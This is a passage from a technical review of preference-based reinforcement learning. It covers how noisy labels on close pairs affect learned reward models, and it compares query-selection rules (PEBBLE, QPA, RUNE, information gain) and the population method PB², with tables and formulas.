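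The Cheetah's 100 queries are one three-thousandth of that number. With $q=0.3$, about 30 answers are decided by coin toss, and in most runs between 10 and 20 of them are wrong. Each pair normally gets only one label, so there is no second label to offset a wrong one. The reward network in B-Pref has three layers of 256 units and more than 130,000 weights. It can probably fit all 100 labels, including the wrong ones, by using any feature that distinguishes the two clips in a pair.

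Suppose the labeller wrongly prefers the slower of two Cheetah clips, and the body happens to be a little lower in that clip than in the other. The reward network can fit the label by rewarding a low body. A policy trained on that reward may make the Cheetah crouch lower than it did in any labelled clip.

Label smoothing, a simple precaution, replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, so that no single label pushes a predicted gap beyond $\ln 19\approx 2.9$. This limits the size of the gap a wrong label can create, but the gap still has the wrong sign. Lee and colleagues tried smoothing on the Walker with 500 queries and 10 per cent of answers flipped, and the gains were marginal.

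### How a clear comparison can order an unclear pair

Close pairs are not always beyond recovery, because other comparisons can reveal their order. Take three segments, A, B and C, with true returns of 40, 38.5 and 37, and a labeller who tosses a coin whenever the gap is below 2. A against B is a toss, and so is B against C. But A and C differ by 3, so the labeller always prefers A. With one label per pair, four outcomes are equally likely:

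| Winner of A against B | Winner of B against C | Order that fits the three labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A, B, C (correct) |
| A | C | A, C, B |
| B | B | B, A, C |
| B | C | None, so all three come out equal |

In the last row the labels form a cycle, with A beating C, C beating B, and B beating A. The loss is lowest when all three returns are equal, so two chance errors on close pairs have cancelled the one reliable label.

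With many labels on each pair, the tosses split evenly and the reliable answer prevails. The gaps from A to B and from B to C are then equal by symmetry. Calling each of them $g$ and writing $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the logistic function, the loss is lowest where

$$s(g)+s(2g)=1.5$$

which gives $g\approx 0.76$. The model predicts that A beats B with a probability of 0.68, although the labels on that pair are split down the middle. Without the labels on A and C, it would predict 0.5.

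This only works if the third segment is clearly different from one member of the close pair and not from the other. For A and B, the third segment's return must lie between 36.5 and 38 or between 40.5 and 42. A segment with a return of 20 loses clearly to both, so it leaves them tied. A varied set of clips is more likely to contain a suitable third segment, but some of the clips must also be of roughly the right quality.

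In practice, a segment rarely appears in several queries. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) discusses the same difficulty for language models, where people typically compare each response only once. One comparison is far too little to estimate a separate score for each response, but a network can still learn because it predicts scores from features that many responses share. For an agent's segments, comparing A with C likewise helps to order A and B only if the network treats their states as related.

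The error bound in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) holds only if such links connect all the options well enough. The paper treats the options as points in a graph and the comparisons as links between them, and it measures connection by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. For the three segments above with equal numbers of labels, this value is 1 if all pairs are compared, 0.5 if nobody compares A with C, and 0 if B never appears in a query.

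However, the theory also assumes that any difference in reward shifts the odds. A Bradley–Terry labeller meets this assumption, so its repeated answers would eventually reveal the gap between A and B. PB²'s labeller doesn't meet it, so answers on A–B and B–C alone would satisfy the connection requirement but reveal nothing about the order of A, B and C, no matter how many were collected.

### Errors on close pairs and errors anywhere

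A reward model with one adjustable weight shows why it matters which pairs are mislabelled. The weight multiplies the true reward and starts at zero. Each label pushes the weight by $y-p$ times the difference in true returns. A wrong label on a pair with returns of 40 and 38.5 pushes it by 0.75 in the wrong direction, while a correct label on a pair with returns of 40 and 20 pushes it by 10 in the right direction. One correct label on the clear pair therefore outweighs 13 wrong labels on the close pair, but a wrong label on the clear pair cancels a correct one. A real network is less protected from errors on close pairs, because two clips with nearly equal returns may differ greatly in features irrelevant to the task.

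The B-Pref benchmark includes Mistake, a labeller that flips labels anywhere, and Stoc, whose errors cluster on close pairs. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, their reimplementation of the 2017 method, on two walking tasks and two Meta-World tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods often performed poorly with Mistake and Stoc, but did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip. On the Quadruped, Equal and Skip even gave better results than Oracle's perfect labels.

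Equal's advantage makes sense given the gradient. Oracle's labels push the predicted rewards of two nearly equal segments apart as though one segment were far better, whereas a tie draws them together, in keeping with the small difference. Skip's advantage needs another explanation, because Skip discards pairs of poor segments, not close pairs. The benchmark also can't show whether errors concentrated on close pairs are worse than errors spread evenly, because Stoc's error rate depends on the pairs it receives while Mistake's is always 10 per cent.

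*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compares labellers that make errors at the same rate but on different pairs. One spreads its errors evenly across pairs, another errs mostly on pairs of clips with similar states and actions, and a third errs mostly on pairs whose predicted returns are closest. The table gives the average final return over five runs at each error rate.

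| Task | Where the errors fall | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Evenly | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker | Similar states and actions | 777 | 658 | 517 | 360 |
| Walker | Closest predicted returns | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |
| Cheetah | Evenly | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Cheetah | Similar states and actions | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Cheetah | Closest predicted returns | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
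| Quadruped | Evenly | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| Quadruped | Similar states and actions | 443 | 278 | 214 | 89 |
| Quadruped | Closest predicted returns | 460 | 340 | 195 | 120 |

Concentrating errors on similar clips, or on pairs with the closest predicted returns, is not consistently worse than spreading them evenly. Errors on similar clips gave a lower return than evenly spread errors in 8 of the 12 comparisons, and errors on pairs with the closest predicted returns did so in 7. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the largest are in both directions. At a 40 per cent error rate, the Walker's return was three times as high with errors on similar clips as with evenly spread errors, while errors on pairs with the closest predicted returns stopped the Cheetah from learning at all.

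The labeller behind that failure reverses every label in the chosen group, so more data would only reinforce the false order. This is much harsher than random guessing, and a labeller that guessed would have to do so on 80 per cent of pairs to reach the same error rate. Every agent in the table also used RIME, which filters out suspected errors and was built for evenly spread ones, so some of the differences may come from the filter.

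*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) gives a more reassuring theoretical result. It considers labels that are less likely to be flipped the further a sample lies from the boundary between preferred and rejected answers. The paper's argument for evenly spread errors still holds in this case, with the constant error rate replaced by an upper bound on the rate.

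### The 10 per cent figure

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites Sun and colleagues for the claim that Bradley–Terry models degrade once more than 10 per cent of labels are wrong. For the original result, Sun and colleagues compared the usual Bradley–Terry reward network for language models with an ordinary classifier that predicts from each response alone whether it won its comparison. The strength of the classifier's prediction is used as the reward.

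Sun and colleagues trained both Bradley–Terry models and classifiers on 40,000 simulated labels, varying the error rate from 5 to 38 per cent. They tested each reward model by using it to choose the best of 500 responses. Bradley–Terry did better when the error rate was below 10 per cent. Both methods got worse as the error rate rose, but the classifiers declined less. The 10 per cent figure is therefore roughly where the classifiers overtake Bradley–Terry, which does not suddenly fail at that point. The figure also comes from a dataset 400 times as large as the Cheetah's, with no agent gathering new behaviour during training.

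The errors in this experiment did depend on the gap, because the simulated labeller followed the Bradley–Terry model, as Stoc does, but with several values of the rationality constant $\beta$. Sun and colleagues calculate the share of correct labels under this model when the quality of responses follows a bell curve. If $\beta$ times the standard deviation of quality is 1, about 67 per cent of labels are right. Doubling either $\beta$ or the standard deviation raises this to 78 per cent. More varied responses can therefore substitute for a better labeller, provided that they vary in quality.

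### Whether confusing near-equals matters

An obvious objection is that only large differences matter, and the labeller still gets those right. If it confuses 40 with 38.5, an agent that adopts the worse behaviour loses less than 4 per cent.

Li and colleagues report a case in which errors on similar images did relatively little harm. They used a small vision-language model as the labeller for CartPole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The model got 46 per cent of the labels wrong, mostly on similar images, yet the agent reached a return of −201, against −2,237 for an agent whose labels had the same share of errors spread evenly. If the model's errors came from random guessing, about 92 per cent of its labels were guesses, and the remaining 8 per cent were enough to teach the task. But CartPole is very easy, since the angle of the pole nearly determines the reward. In a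 robot soccer task, where the same model erred equally often, the agent failed with either kind of error.

In harder tasks, guessed labels use up queries that are already limited. If the labeller can judge only about 30 per cent of the pairs, as in the S-EPOA experiments at the highest threshold, 100 queries yield about 30 informative answers. To test what happens when most pairs are close, Sun and colleagues ranked ten responses to each prompt by true reward and compared either the middle two or the best with the worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the responses chosen. Comparing responses to different prompts helped substantially with the middle pairs and mattered much less with the best-and-worst pairs. This is good evidence that training mostly on close pairs is harmful, but the middle pairs also covered a narrower range of quality, so label errors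 may not be the only cause.

Luo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in theory by bounding regret, the true reward lost by choosing whatever the learned reward rates highest. Up to a constant, regret is at most the squared error of the learned reward raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the best option is rarely close to a tie. A squared error of 0.001 gives 0.1 at $\alpha=0$, 0.03 at $\alpha=0.5$ and close to 0.001 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. In their simulations, regret rose as they turned 10 to 80 per cent of comparisons into near coin tosses. But they did this regardless of the true gap between options, so the simulations show the effect of ambiguous labels in general, not of errors on close pairs specifically.

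Close pairs can still be useful. When Lee and colleagues had PEBBLE select the pairs it was least certain about on Quadruped, the Equal labeller declared more ties, yet the agent earned higher returns than with other ways of choosing pairs. Once the model has learned which of two very different clips is better, another label on them adds almost no information. The most useful pair is probably one just far enough apart for the labeller to judge.

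The objection also assumes that the agent chooses between the two clips in the query, but the agent searches all the behaviour available to it. Suppose a Cheetah running at 5.2 metres per second earns a return only 1 higher than one running at 5, and a false label favours the slower run. If the network learns to reward slower running and no other label corrects this, the policy may slow to 3 metres per second and lose 10 in return. A single clear comparison between a fast run and a slow one could prevent this.

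Errors that each lose little return can together prevent progress. Suppose an agent could double its return from 400 to 800 in 20 steps of about 3.5 per cent each. Under PB²'s rule with $\epsilon=0.05$, the labeller would choose at random in every comparison between one version of the agent and the next, so the labels would not indicate which version is better. With 10 steps of about 7 per cent each, the labeller would answer correctly at $\epsilon=0.05$ but still guess at $\epsilon=0.1$. The program would avoid this problem if it also asked the labeller to compare the latest behaviour with much older clips.

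PB²'s results suggest that these effects can be large. Driss and colleagues found that at $\epsilon=0.1$, QPA, a single-agent method that requests labels on the agent's current behaviour, reached only about 400 on the Walker, against about 750 for their population. With perfect labels the two methods had performed comparably. The gap is much larger than the loss of about 10 per cent expected under the objection, which is based on the fact that this labeller never confuses returns that differ by more than 10 per cent. The CartPole agent coped with far more errors, perhaps because its few clear pairs were enough for such a simple task. A Walker that always moves in much the same way may not produce even a few clear pairs.

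## Why a single agent ends up asking about similar behaviour

An agent practises whatever its reward model currently scores highest, so its clips become more alike. People mislabel similar clips more often, and even a correct label on two versions of one movement gives no information about movements the agent has never tried. Researchers have devised several rules for choosing better pairs of clips to label, but the choice is limited to clips the agent has already produced.

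### The narrowing loop

The loop has four steps:

1. The program fits the reward model to all the labels so far.
2. The policy trains on that reward and drops behaviour with lower scores.
3. The program takes its next queries from the agent's behaviour, so both clips in a pair often show the same movement.
4. The labels rank small variations on that movement. The reward model becomes more precise about them but gains no information about anything else, and the loop starts again.

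*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Cheetah may roll over when its labels come from the hand-written reward, which counts forward speed and ignores posture. Suppose a Cheetah has learned to slide along on its back at about 2 metres per second. Two clips at 2.0 and 2.1 metres per second have true returns of 10 and 10.5, close enough that PB²'s simulated labeller chooses between them at random when $\epsilon=0.05$. The labeller would clearly prefer a clip of upright running at 5 metres per second, which would have a return of 25, but no such clip exists because this agent has never run upright.

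The labels here are unreliable, and the agent also does not discover that the labeller prefers running. A more careful labeller would fix the first problem but not the second. If the clips showed slides at 1 and 2 metres per second, every label would be correct, but the agent would still learn nothing about running. Unreliable labels can harm even an agent that already runs near top speed and has little left to discover.

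The reward model extrapolates from labelled clips to score behaviour that none of them show. If the score is too high, the policy tries the behaviour, clips of it appear in queries, and the labels tend to bring the score down. If the score is too low, the policy avoids the behaviour, so the mistake tends to go uncorrected.

Soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions counteracts the narrowing, and Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, performed worse when they removed it. But random actions mostly produce variations on the current movement, and in the square navigation task they gave a single agent only moderate variety, according to Driss and colleagues. Driss and colleagues suggest that one policy network may be unable to represent several distinct ways of doing a task, and that a network's earliest experience may shape it too strongly (primacy bias).

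### Choosing clips from old experience

PEBBLE draws its queries from stored experience, which includes clips from earlier stages of training. In Hu and colleagues' tests, its query buffer held up to 100 episodes. The Walker and Cheetah tasks had a round of labels every 20 episodes, so a full buffer spanned about five versions of the reward model. A query could therefore pair the agent's latest movement with a much clumsier earlier one, making the comparison easy to judge.

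But many labels then concern behaviour the agent has already given up, a problem Hu and colleagues call query-policy misalignment. They calculated how likely the current policy was to produce the actions in the clips that PEBBLE selected, and the likelihood was low. Labels on such clips may improve the reward model overall without affecting any choice the agent now faces.

An experiment with an agent crossing an open square illustrates the problem. The agent could make eight queries, one at a time, each comparing two five-step clips. Whether PEBBLE picked pairs at random or by ensemble disagreement, the clips mostly came from places the current policy no longer visited. Picking recent clips instead led to much faster learning.

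Driss and colleagues did not find this advantage on a very similar task with longer clips. After eight queries, QPA's average return was −235 and PEBBLE's was −196, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference means little. The two experiments together are weak evidence for either rule on this task.

Old experience also reveals little about untried behaviour, because the buffer contains only what the agent has done. As Hu and colleagues point out, searching it for better behaviour succeeds only by chance. Choosing more varied queries doesn't solve this either. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues tested a rule that selects pairs as different as possible from the other pairs in the same round. On the Quadruped, it did no better than picking pairs at random. However, the rule makes the pairs differ from one another without requiring the two clips within a pair to differ.

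### Choosing only recent clips

Unlike PEBBLE, QPA (query-policy alignment) picks pairs at random from a query buffer limited to the latest 10 episodes in most tasks. It needs only one reward network because it doesn't use disagreement between networks to choose pairs.

Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. Let $e_r$ be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and $e_Q$ the critic's average error over the same states and actions. The average error in the estimated long-term true reward is then at most

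$$\frac{e_r}{1-\gamma}+e_Q$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 per step contributes at most 1 to the total, where the highest possible value is 100. Reward errors in places the policy never visits do not appear in the bound. When labels are few, it therefore makes sense to use them on behaviour in the places the policy visits.

The bound covers only how accurately the agent can evaluate its current behaviour. To improve, the agent must also compare that behaviour with alternatives. For a Cheetah sliding on its back, the bound can be very small while the reward model is completely wrong about running.

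The method did well in practice. The table gives average final returns over five runs with labels that always favour the higher true return. SURF extends PEBBLE by also training on unlabelled pairs when the reward model predicts the label with high confidence.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
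| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods in every row. On the Walker walking task, its lead over PEBBLE is roughly four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. On the Quadruped walking task, the lead is only about one standard error.

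The methods also differ in other ways, since QPA takes half of the policy's training data from recent episodes and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label. But Hu and colleagues also tested the recent-query rule separately. Adding only this rule to PEBBLE clearly improved results on the Cheetah and both Walker tasks. Returns fell when they took 20 or 50 per cent of QPA's queries from the whole buffer instead.

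A reward learned from behaviour close to the current policy's may also guide training better than the true reward. In the open square, the learned reward penalised detours more heavily than a reward based on distance to the goal. On some harder tasks, QPA's agents learned faster at first than agents trained on the true reward.

Returns fell with older clips, which is evidence against mixing old clips with new ones as a remedy for close pairs. However, the labeller in those tests never made a mistake, so the tests measured the benefit of recent clips without the errors that close pairs cause. Older clips might help more when the labeller guesses on close pairs.

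One experiment did use people, two of whom gave 100 labels in total on the Cheetah, and QPA again did better than PEBBLE. The labellers could skip pairs that they found hard to judge, and skipped pairs did not count towards the 100, so they may have watched more pairs than they labelled. The result shows that QPA can learn from human answers, but not how much human time it needs.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that recent clips can be too similar. They tried buffers of 5, 10 and 50 episodes, and the 5-episode buffer did not always help, perhaps because pairs from so few episodes tend to be alike and therefore less informative. On the Walker and the Cheetah, even 10 episodes cover only the second half of the 20,000 steps between rounds of queries, so every clip comes from training on a single version of the reward model. The varied clips from the 9,000-step pretraining phase are gone from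 the buffer by the second round.

### Exploring where reward models disagree

Another option is to change what the agent does between queries. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward networks and give the agent extra reward where their predictions differ. Their method, RUNE, uses the reward

$$r^{\text{total}}(s_t,a_t)=m(s_t,a_t)+w_t\,d(s_t,a_t)$$

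where $m$ is the average of the three predicted rewards and $d$ is their standard deviation. The weight starts at $w_0=0.05$ and shrinks by a fixed proportion at each training step. Liang and colleagues tried rates at which it halves about every 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps.

This addresses part of the narrowing loop. If two networks give running a low score and the third gives it a high one, the disagreement makes running more attractive to the agent. The effect is small because a standard deviation of 0.4 adds only 0.02 to the reward at the start.

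RUNE was at least as successful as the same method without the bonus in all 14 comparisons, which covered seven Meta-World tasks at two query budgets each. With 10,000 queries, the success rate for sweeping an object into a hole rose from 80 to 100 per cent. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the spread that Liang and colleagues report is consistent with one run failing completely without the bonus and none failing with it. The consistency across tasks is more convincing than any single gain. On a door-opening task, the reward learned with the bonus was also closer to the true reward across states reached by random actions, which suggests that the agent's wider experience improved the reward model. The labels contained no errors, as in the main QPA tests.

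RUNE can't help where the networks agree on a wrong prediction. They start from different random weights but learn from the same labels, so they may extrapolate in similar ways. If all three score running equally low, the bonus for running is zero. In Driss and colleagues' navigation task, for example, several networks produced very similar reward maps, and agents trained on them followed largely overlapping paths. Using five or seven networks instead of three did not noticeably improve RUNE in Liang and colleagues' door-opening test, perhaps because the extra networks added little new disagreement or because three were enough.

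The bonus also fades, since its weight falls on a fixed schedule, and Liang and colleagues expect the disagreement itself to shrink towards zero as labels accumulate. So late in training, when clips tend to be most alike, RUNE behaves much like PEBBLE. Driss and colleagues are concerned that while the bonus is still active, it may lead the agent to places irrelevant to its current abilities.

### Why disagreement favours close pairs

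RUNE still takes its queries from stored experience and, like many versions of PEBBLE, picks the pairs on which the networks disagree most. In the S-EPOA paper, Mu and colleagues prove an approximate result (Proposition 1) that this rule favours pairs with nearly equal true returns.

The logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Suppose a network overestimates the gap between two segments by 2. If the true gap is 0, its predicted preference rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If the true gap is 10, the prediction is already above 0.999 and hardly changes. Errors of the same size therefore produce much larger disagreements on close pairs than on clear ones.

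Proposition 1 assumes that each network's estimate of a segment's return equals the true return plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $c$, which is the same for every segment. They are independent between networks and also between the two segments of a pair. For a true gap of $\Delta$, the variance of the predicted preferences is then approximately

$$V\approx p(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right),\qquad p=s\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{k}\right),\qquad k=\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi c^2}{4}}$$

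where $s$ is the logistic function. The last factor of $V$ doesn't depend on the gap, and $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, which happens at a gap of zero.

With $c=2$, $k$ is about 2.04. The variance is 0.127 at a gap of 0, where $p=0.5$, and 0.055 at a gap of 4, where $p=0.88$. For the pair with true returns of 40 and 38.5, the variance is 0.111, and for a pair with a gap of 10 it is about 0.004. A program that keeps the pairs with the highest variance would almost always choose the first of these pairs over the second.

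Two of the assumptions are doubtful in practice. The first is that errors on the two segments are independent. If the segments look alike, a network that overestimates one will probably overestimate the other by a similar amount, and the errors largely cancel. At a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors, the same approximation gives a variance of only 0.032 at a gap of 0, which is below the 0.055 for a pair with independent errors and a gap of 4. If the segments are identical, every network predicts one half and the variance is zero. Proposition 1 therefore applies to segments that have similar returns but look different enough for the networks to make separate errors.

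The second is that $c$ is the same everywhere. But an ensemble is useful because its networks should differ more on unfamiliar behaviour. If $c$ is 4 for an unfamiliar pair with a gap of 4, the variance is 0.137, slightly more than for a familiar pair with no gap. Disagreement can then select a question that is both new and easier to answer, provided the agent has produced the unfamiliar clips and the networks do differ on them.

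Experiments agree with the direction of the result. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the simulated labeller had to guess on most of the pairs chosen by disagreement, but the tests had no randomly chosen pairs for comparison. The B-Pref benchmark did compare the two, and uncertainty-based rules produced more ties than random choice. Agents trained with those rules also earned higher returns, but this doesn't show that the rules are safe with a labeller who guesses, because ties, unlike guesses, don't add wrong labels.

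### When two identical clips score highest

Identical clips get the lowest possible score under the disagreement rule but the highest possible under volume removal, another popular rule. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved the volume removal result in *Asking Easy Questions*, for robots that learn a reward from people's choices.

In their setting, the program keeps a large set of candidate reward functions that could explain the answers so far. Each answer makes some candidates less plausible, and volume removal picks the question expected to reduce the total plausibility most. For a question with two options, its score is

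$$1-\bar p^2-(1-\bar p)^2$$

where $\bar p$ is the predicted chance that the person picks the first option, averaged over the candidates. The score is highest at $\bar p=0.5$. Two identical clips always give 0.5, so they are a perfect question under this rule even though the answer contains no information.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast it should move, with all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Under volume removal, the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would rule out half of the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two movements apart.

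PEBBLE's default rule has the same weakness, since it favours pairs whose predicted preference is close to one half, and for two identical clips it is exactly one half. Exact copies are rare in a random batch of candidate pairs, which limits the damage. Bıyık and colleagues similarly found that volume removal works in practice because the search usually misses the mathematically best question and returns another.

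Their solution is to maximise information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function. For $M$ equally plausible candidates, it is

$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of choosing the first option if candidate $i$ is correct. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits: it is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the candidates. A good question has an answer that the program can't predict but the person finds obvious.

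The table applies three rules to questions about which there are just two candidate reward functions.

| Question | Chance of choosing the first clip under each candidate | Volume removal | Variance (disagreement) | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard to judge | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Easy to judge, answer unknown | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
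| Easy to judge, answer known | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score, although only the third is worth asking. Disagreement and information gain both rank the third question highest, so disagreement does not always lead to hard questions. It does in Proposition 1 because each network's errors are random and equally large for every segment.

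Bıyık and colleagues recruited 15 participants for two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing an object into baskets) and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart with these questions, and preferred the behaviour that resulted from them.

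These results don't carry over fully to an agent that is still learning. Bıyık and colleagues' rewards were weighted sums of a few hand-chosen features, so the program could keep a good sample of the plausible rewards. PbRL uses a few neural networks instead, and if they all make the same wrong prediction, the calculated information gain will be close to zero for the question that would correct it. The formula also relies on an accurate model of when people become unsure.

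In the simulations, the program generated 500,000 possible questions from random actions, so its choice did not depend on what any agent had learned. A PbRL program with a single agent, however, can usually choose clips only from that agent's experience. If a Cheetah has only ever slid on its back, information gain can select the most useful pair of sliding clips, but it can't produce a clip of running.

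### A single agent stuck in a maze

Driss and colleagues show a single agent getting stuck in their maze task, PointMaze, where the hand-made reward is higher along the correct route. They compared QPA with their own method, PB², which trains three agents, two of which can earn a bonus for being distinguishable from the others. Both methods take queries from recent behaviour.

After the same four initial queries, the two reward models were similar and gave their highest scores to the upper-left part of the maze, although the true reward is highest elsewhere. This error is unsurprising, because four comparisons are far too few to learn the reward across a maze.

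From then on, QPA's single agent increasingly concentrated on the upper left. Its new clips came from there, so the labels could only show which paths within that area were better. Even perfect labels would not have revealed a better route elsewhere. After 20 queries, the agent was still there.

PB²'s three agents spread to different parts of the maze. By 12 queries, one of them had found a path to the region with high true reward, while the other two had not. The program could then pair clips from the successful agent with clips from the other two. These pairs are easy to judge, and their labels contradict the higher reward that the reward model predicted for the upper left. Because all three agents share one reward model, the correction applied to the other two as well, and by 16 queries all three were heading for the better region.

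This example shows how an underestimate can persist with one agent and how a second kind of behaviour can expose it, but a single maze can't establish how often agents get stuck. Driss and colleagues describe the finding as empirical and "not a formal impossibility result". QPA's agent could have left the upper left through a run of random actions, or different first queries might have pointed it towards the right corridor. PB² also has both more agents and a bonus for being different, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Three agents without the bonus might have found the route too, or all three might have gone to the upper left.

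## How to train a population of agents that behave differently

PB² alternates between asking for preferences and training, as is usual in preference-based reinforcement learning, with three agents that share one reward model. Two of the agents can receive a bonus for behaviour that distinguishes them from the others.

### The procedure

Each of the three agents has its own policy, critic and replay buffer. One agent, the anchor, trains only on the learned reward. The other two, which Driss and colleagues call explorers, can also earn the diversity bonus. The agents share a reward model, which is a single network whose output lies between −1 and 1. A separate network, the discriminator, takes in a state and estimates the probability that each agent visited it.

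Training runs as follows:

1. Before any questions, each agent practises with a reward for novelty alone, as in PEBBLE. This phase lasts 9,000 steps in the walking and running tasks.
2. All three agents act, and each stores its steps in its own buffer.
3. When a round of queries is due, the program takes recent segments from every buffer, pairs them at random and puts the pairs to the labeller.
4. It fits the reward model to all the labels so far and recalculates the rewards in the three buffers.
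5. It copies the anchor's policy and critic to both explorers and switches off the diversity bonus for about 5,000 steps.
6. The anchor trains on the learned reward. Each explorer trains on the learned reward plus the bonus, provided that its return is close enough to the anchor's.
7. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of states from the three agents. Acting and training continue until the next round.

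The main settings differ between the two groups of tasks:

| Setting | Walking and running | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 100 for Cheetah and Walker walking, 250 for Walker running, 1,000 for Quadruped | 10 in the open square, 20 in the maze |
| Training steps | 500,000 | 20,000 in the open square, 80,000 in the maze |
| Steps between rounds | 20,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Queries per round | 10 | 2 to 4 |
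| Weight of the bonus, λ | 0.25 | 0.5 |

These settings cannot all apply to the Quadruped. Ten queries every 20,000 steps add up to about 250 in 500,000 steps, which matches the budget for Walker running but is only a quarter of the Quadruped's. Repeating the Quadruped experiment would take about 40 queries per round, or ten queries about every 5,000 steps.

If the program draws equal numbers of segments from the three agents and pairs them at random, each pair has a two-thirds chance of comparing different agents. In a round of ten queries, that is six or seven on average. The others compare two segments from the same agent and may be as hard to judge as queries in single-agent training.

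Driss and colleagues kept the population to three agents because they could ask so few questions per round. With five agents, four fifths of the pairs would compare clips from different agents, but a round of ten queries would show only four clips of each agent. Training three policies also takes more computation than training one, which they accept because human answers are usually scarcer than computing time. In the detailed pseudocode, all three agents act at every time step, so together they gather three times as much experience as one agent would.

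### The size of the bonus

Each explorer $i$ looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(\hat r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[R_i\ge\alpha R_{\text{anchor}}]\,\log q(i|s_t)\Big)\right]$$

Here $q(i|s_t)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to agent $i$ given the state $s_t$. $R_i$ and $R_{\text{anchor}}$ are the two agents' recent average returns under the learned reward. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the bonus applies only when the condition is true. Driss and colleagues set $\alpha$ to about 0.9.

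The discriminator learns by minimising a cross-entropy loss over the agents and the states they visit:

$$L_{\text{disc}}=-\mathbb{E}_{i,\;s\sim\pi_i}\big[\log q(i|s)\big]$$

A discriminator has a loss of $\ln 3$, about 1.10, if it gives each of three agents a probability of one third, and a loss of 0 if it always gives the right agent a probability of 1. The explorers' bonus rises as this loss falls, so the explorers and the discriminator are both trained to lower it.

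The detailed pseudocode also subtracts $\log p(i)$ from the bonus, where $p(i)$ is the chance of picking agent $i$ at random, or one third. This makes the bonus zero when the discriminator cannot tell the agents apart. With $\lambda=0.25$, and before any normalisation, the values are:

| Probability given to the right agent | log q − log p | Bonus per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.20 | −0.30 |
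| 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.27 |

The penalty for looking like another agent can therefore exceed the reward for being recognisable. An explorer that moves from a state where the discriminator gives it a probability of 0.1 to one where it gives 0.8 gains 0.52 in reward. This gain can outweigh a large fall in the learned reward, which is at most 1 per step.

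Without the subtraction, every value in the last column would be 0.27 lower and none would be above zero. An agent could then gain by ending an episode early in tasks that allow it. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for the constant in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018). The constant matters less in the walking and running tasks, which always last 1,000 steps.

### Recognisable agents and mutual information

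The bonus comes from that paper's method, DIAYN, which trains an agent without any task reward. At the start of each episode, the program picks a random skill number $z$ and feeds it, along with the state, to a single policy network. The agent earns $\log q(z|s)-\log p(z)$ at every step. With this reward alone, a simulated Cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. PB² replaces the skill number with an agent's index and adds the bonus to a reward learned from preferences.

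The theory behind both methods rests on mutual information, the amount by which seeing a state reduces uncertainty about which agent visited it. If $Z$ is the agent's number and $S$ the state, then

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z|S)$$

The first term is the uncertainty before seeing the state. For three equally likely agents it is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The second is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, equal to $-\mathbb{E}[\log p(z|s)]$, where $p(z|s)$ is the true probability that agent $z$ visited $s$. Nobody knows this probability exactly, so the discriminator's estimate $q(z|s)$ takes its place. No estimate can have a higher average log probability than the true one, which gives

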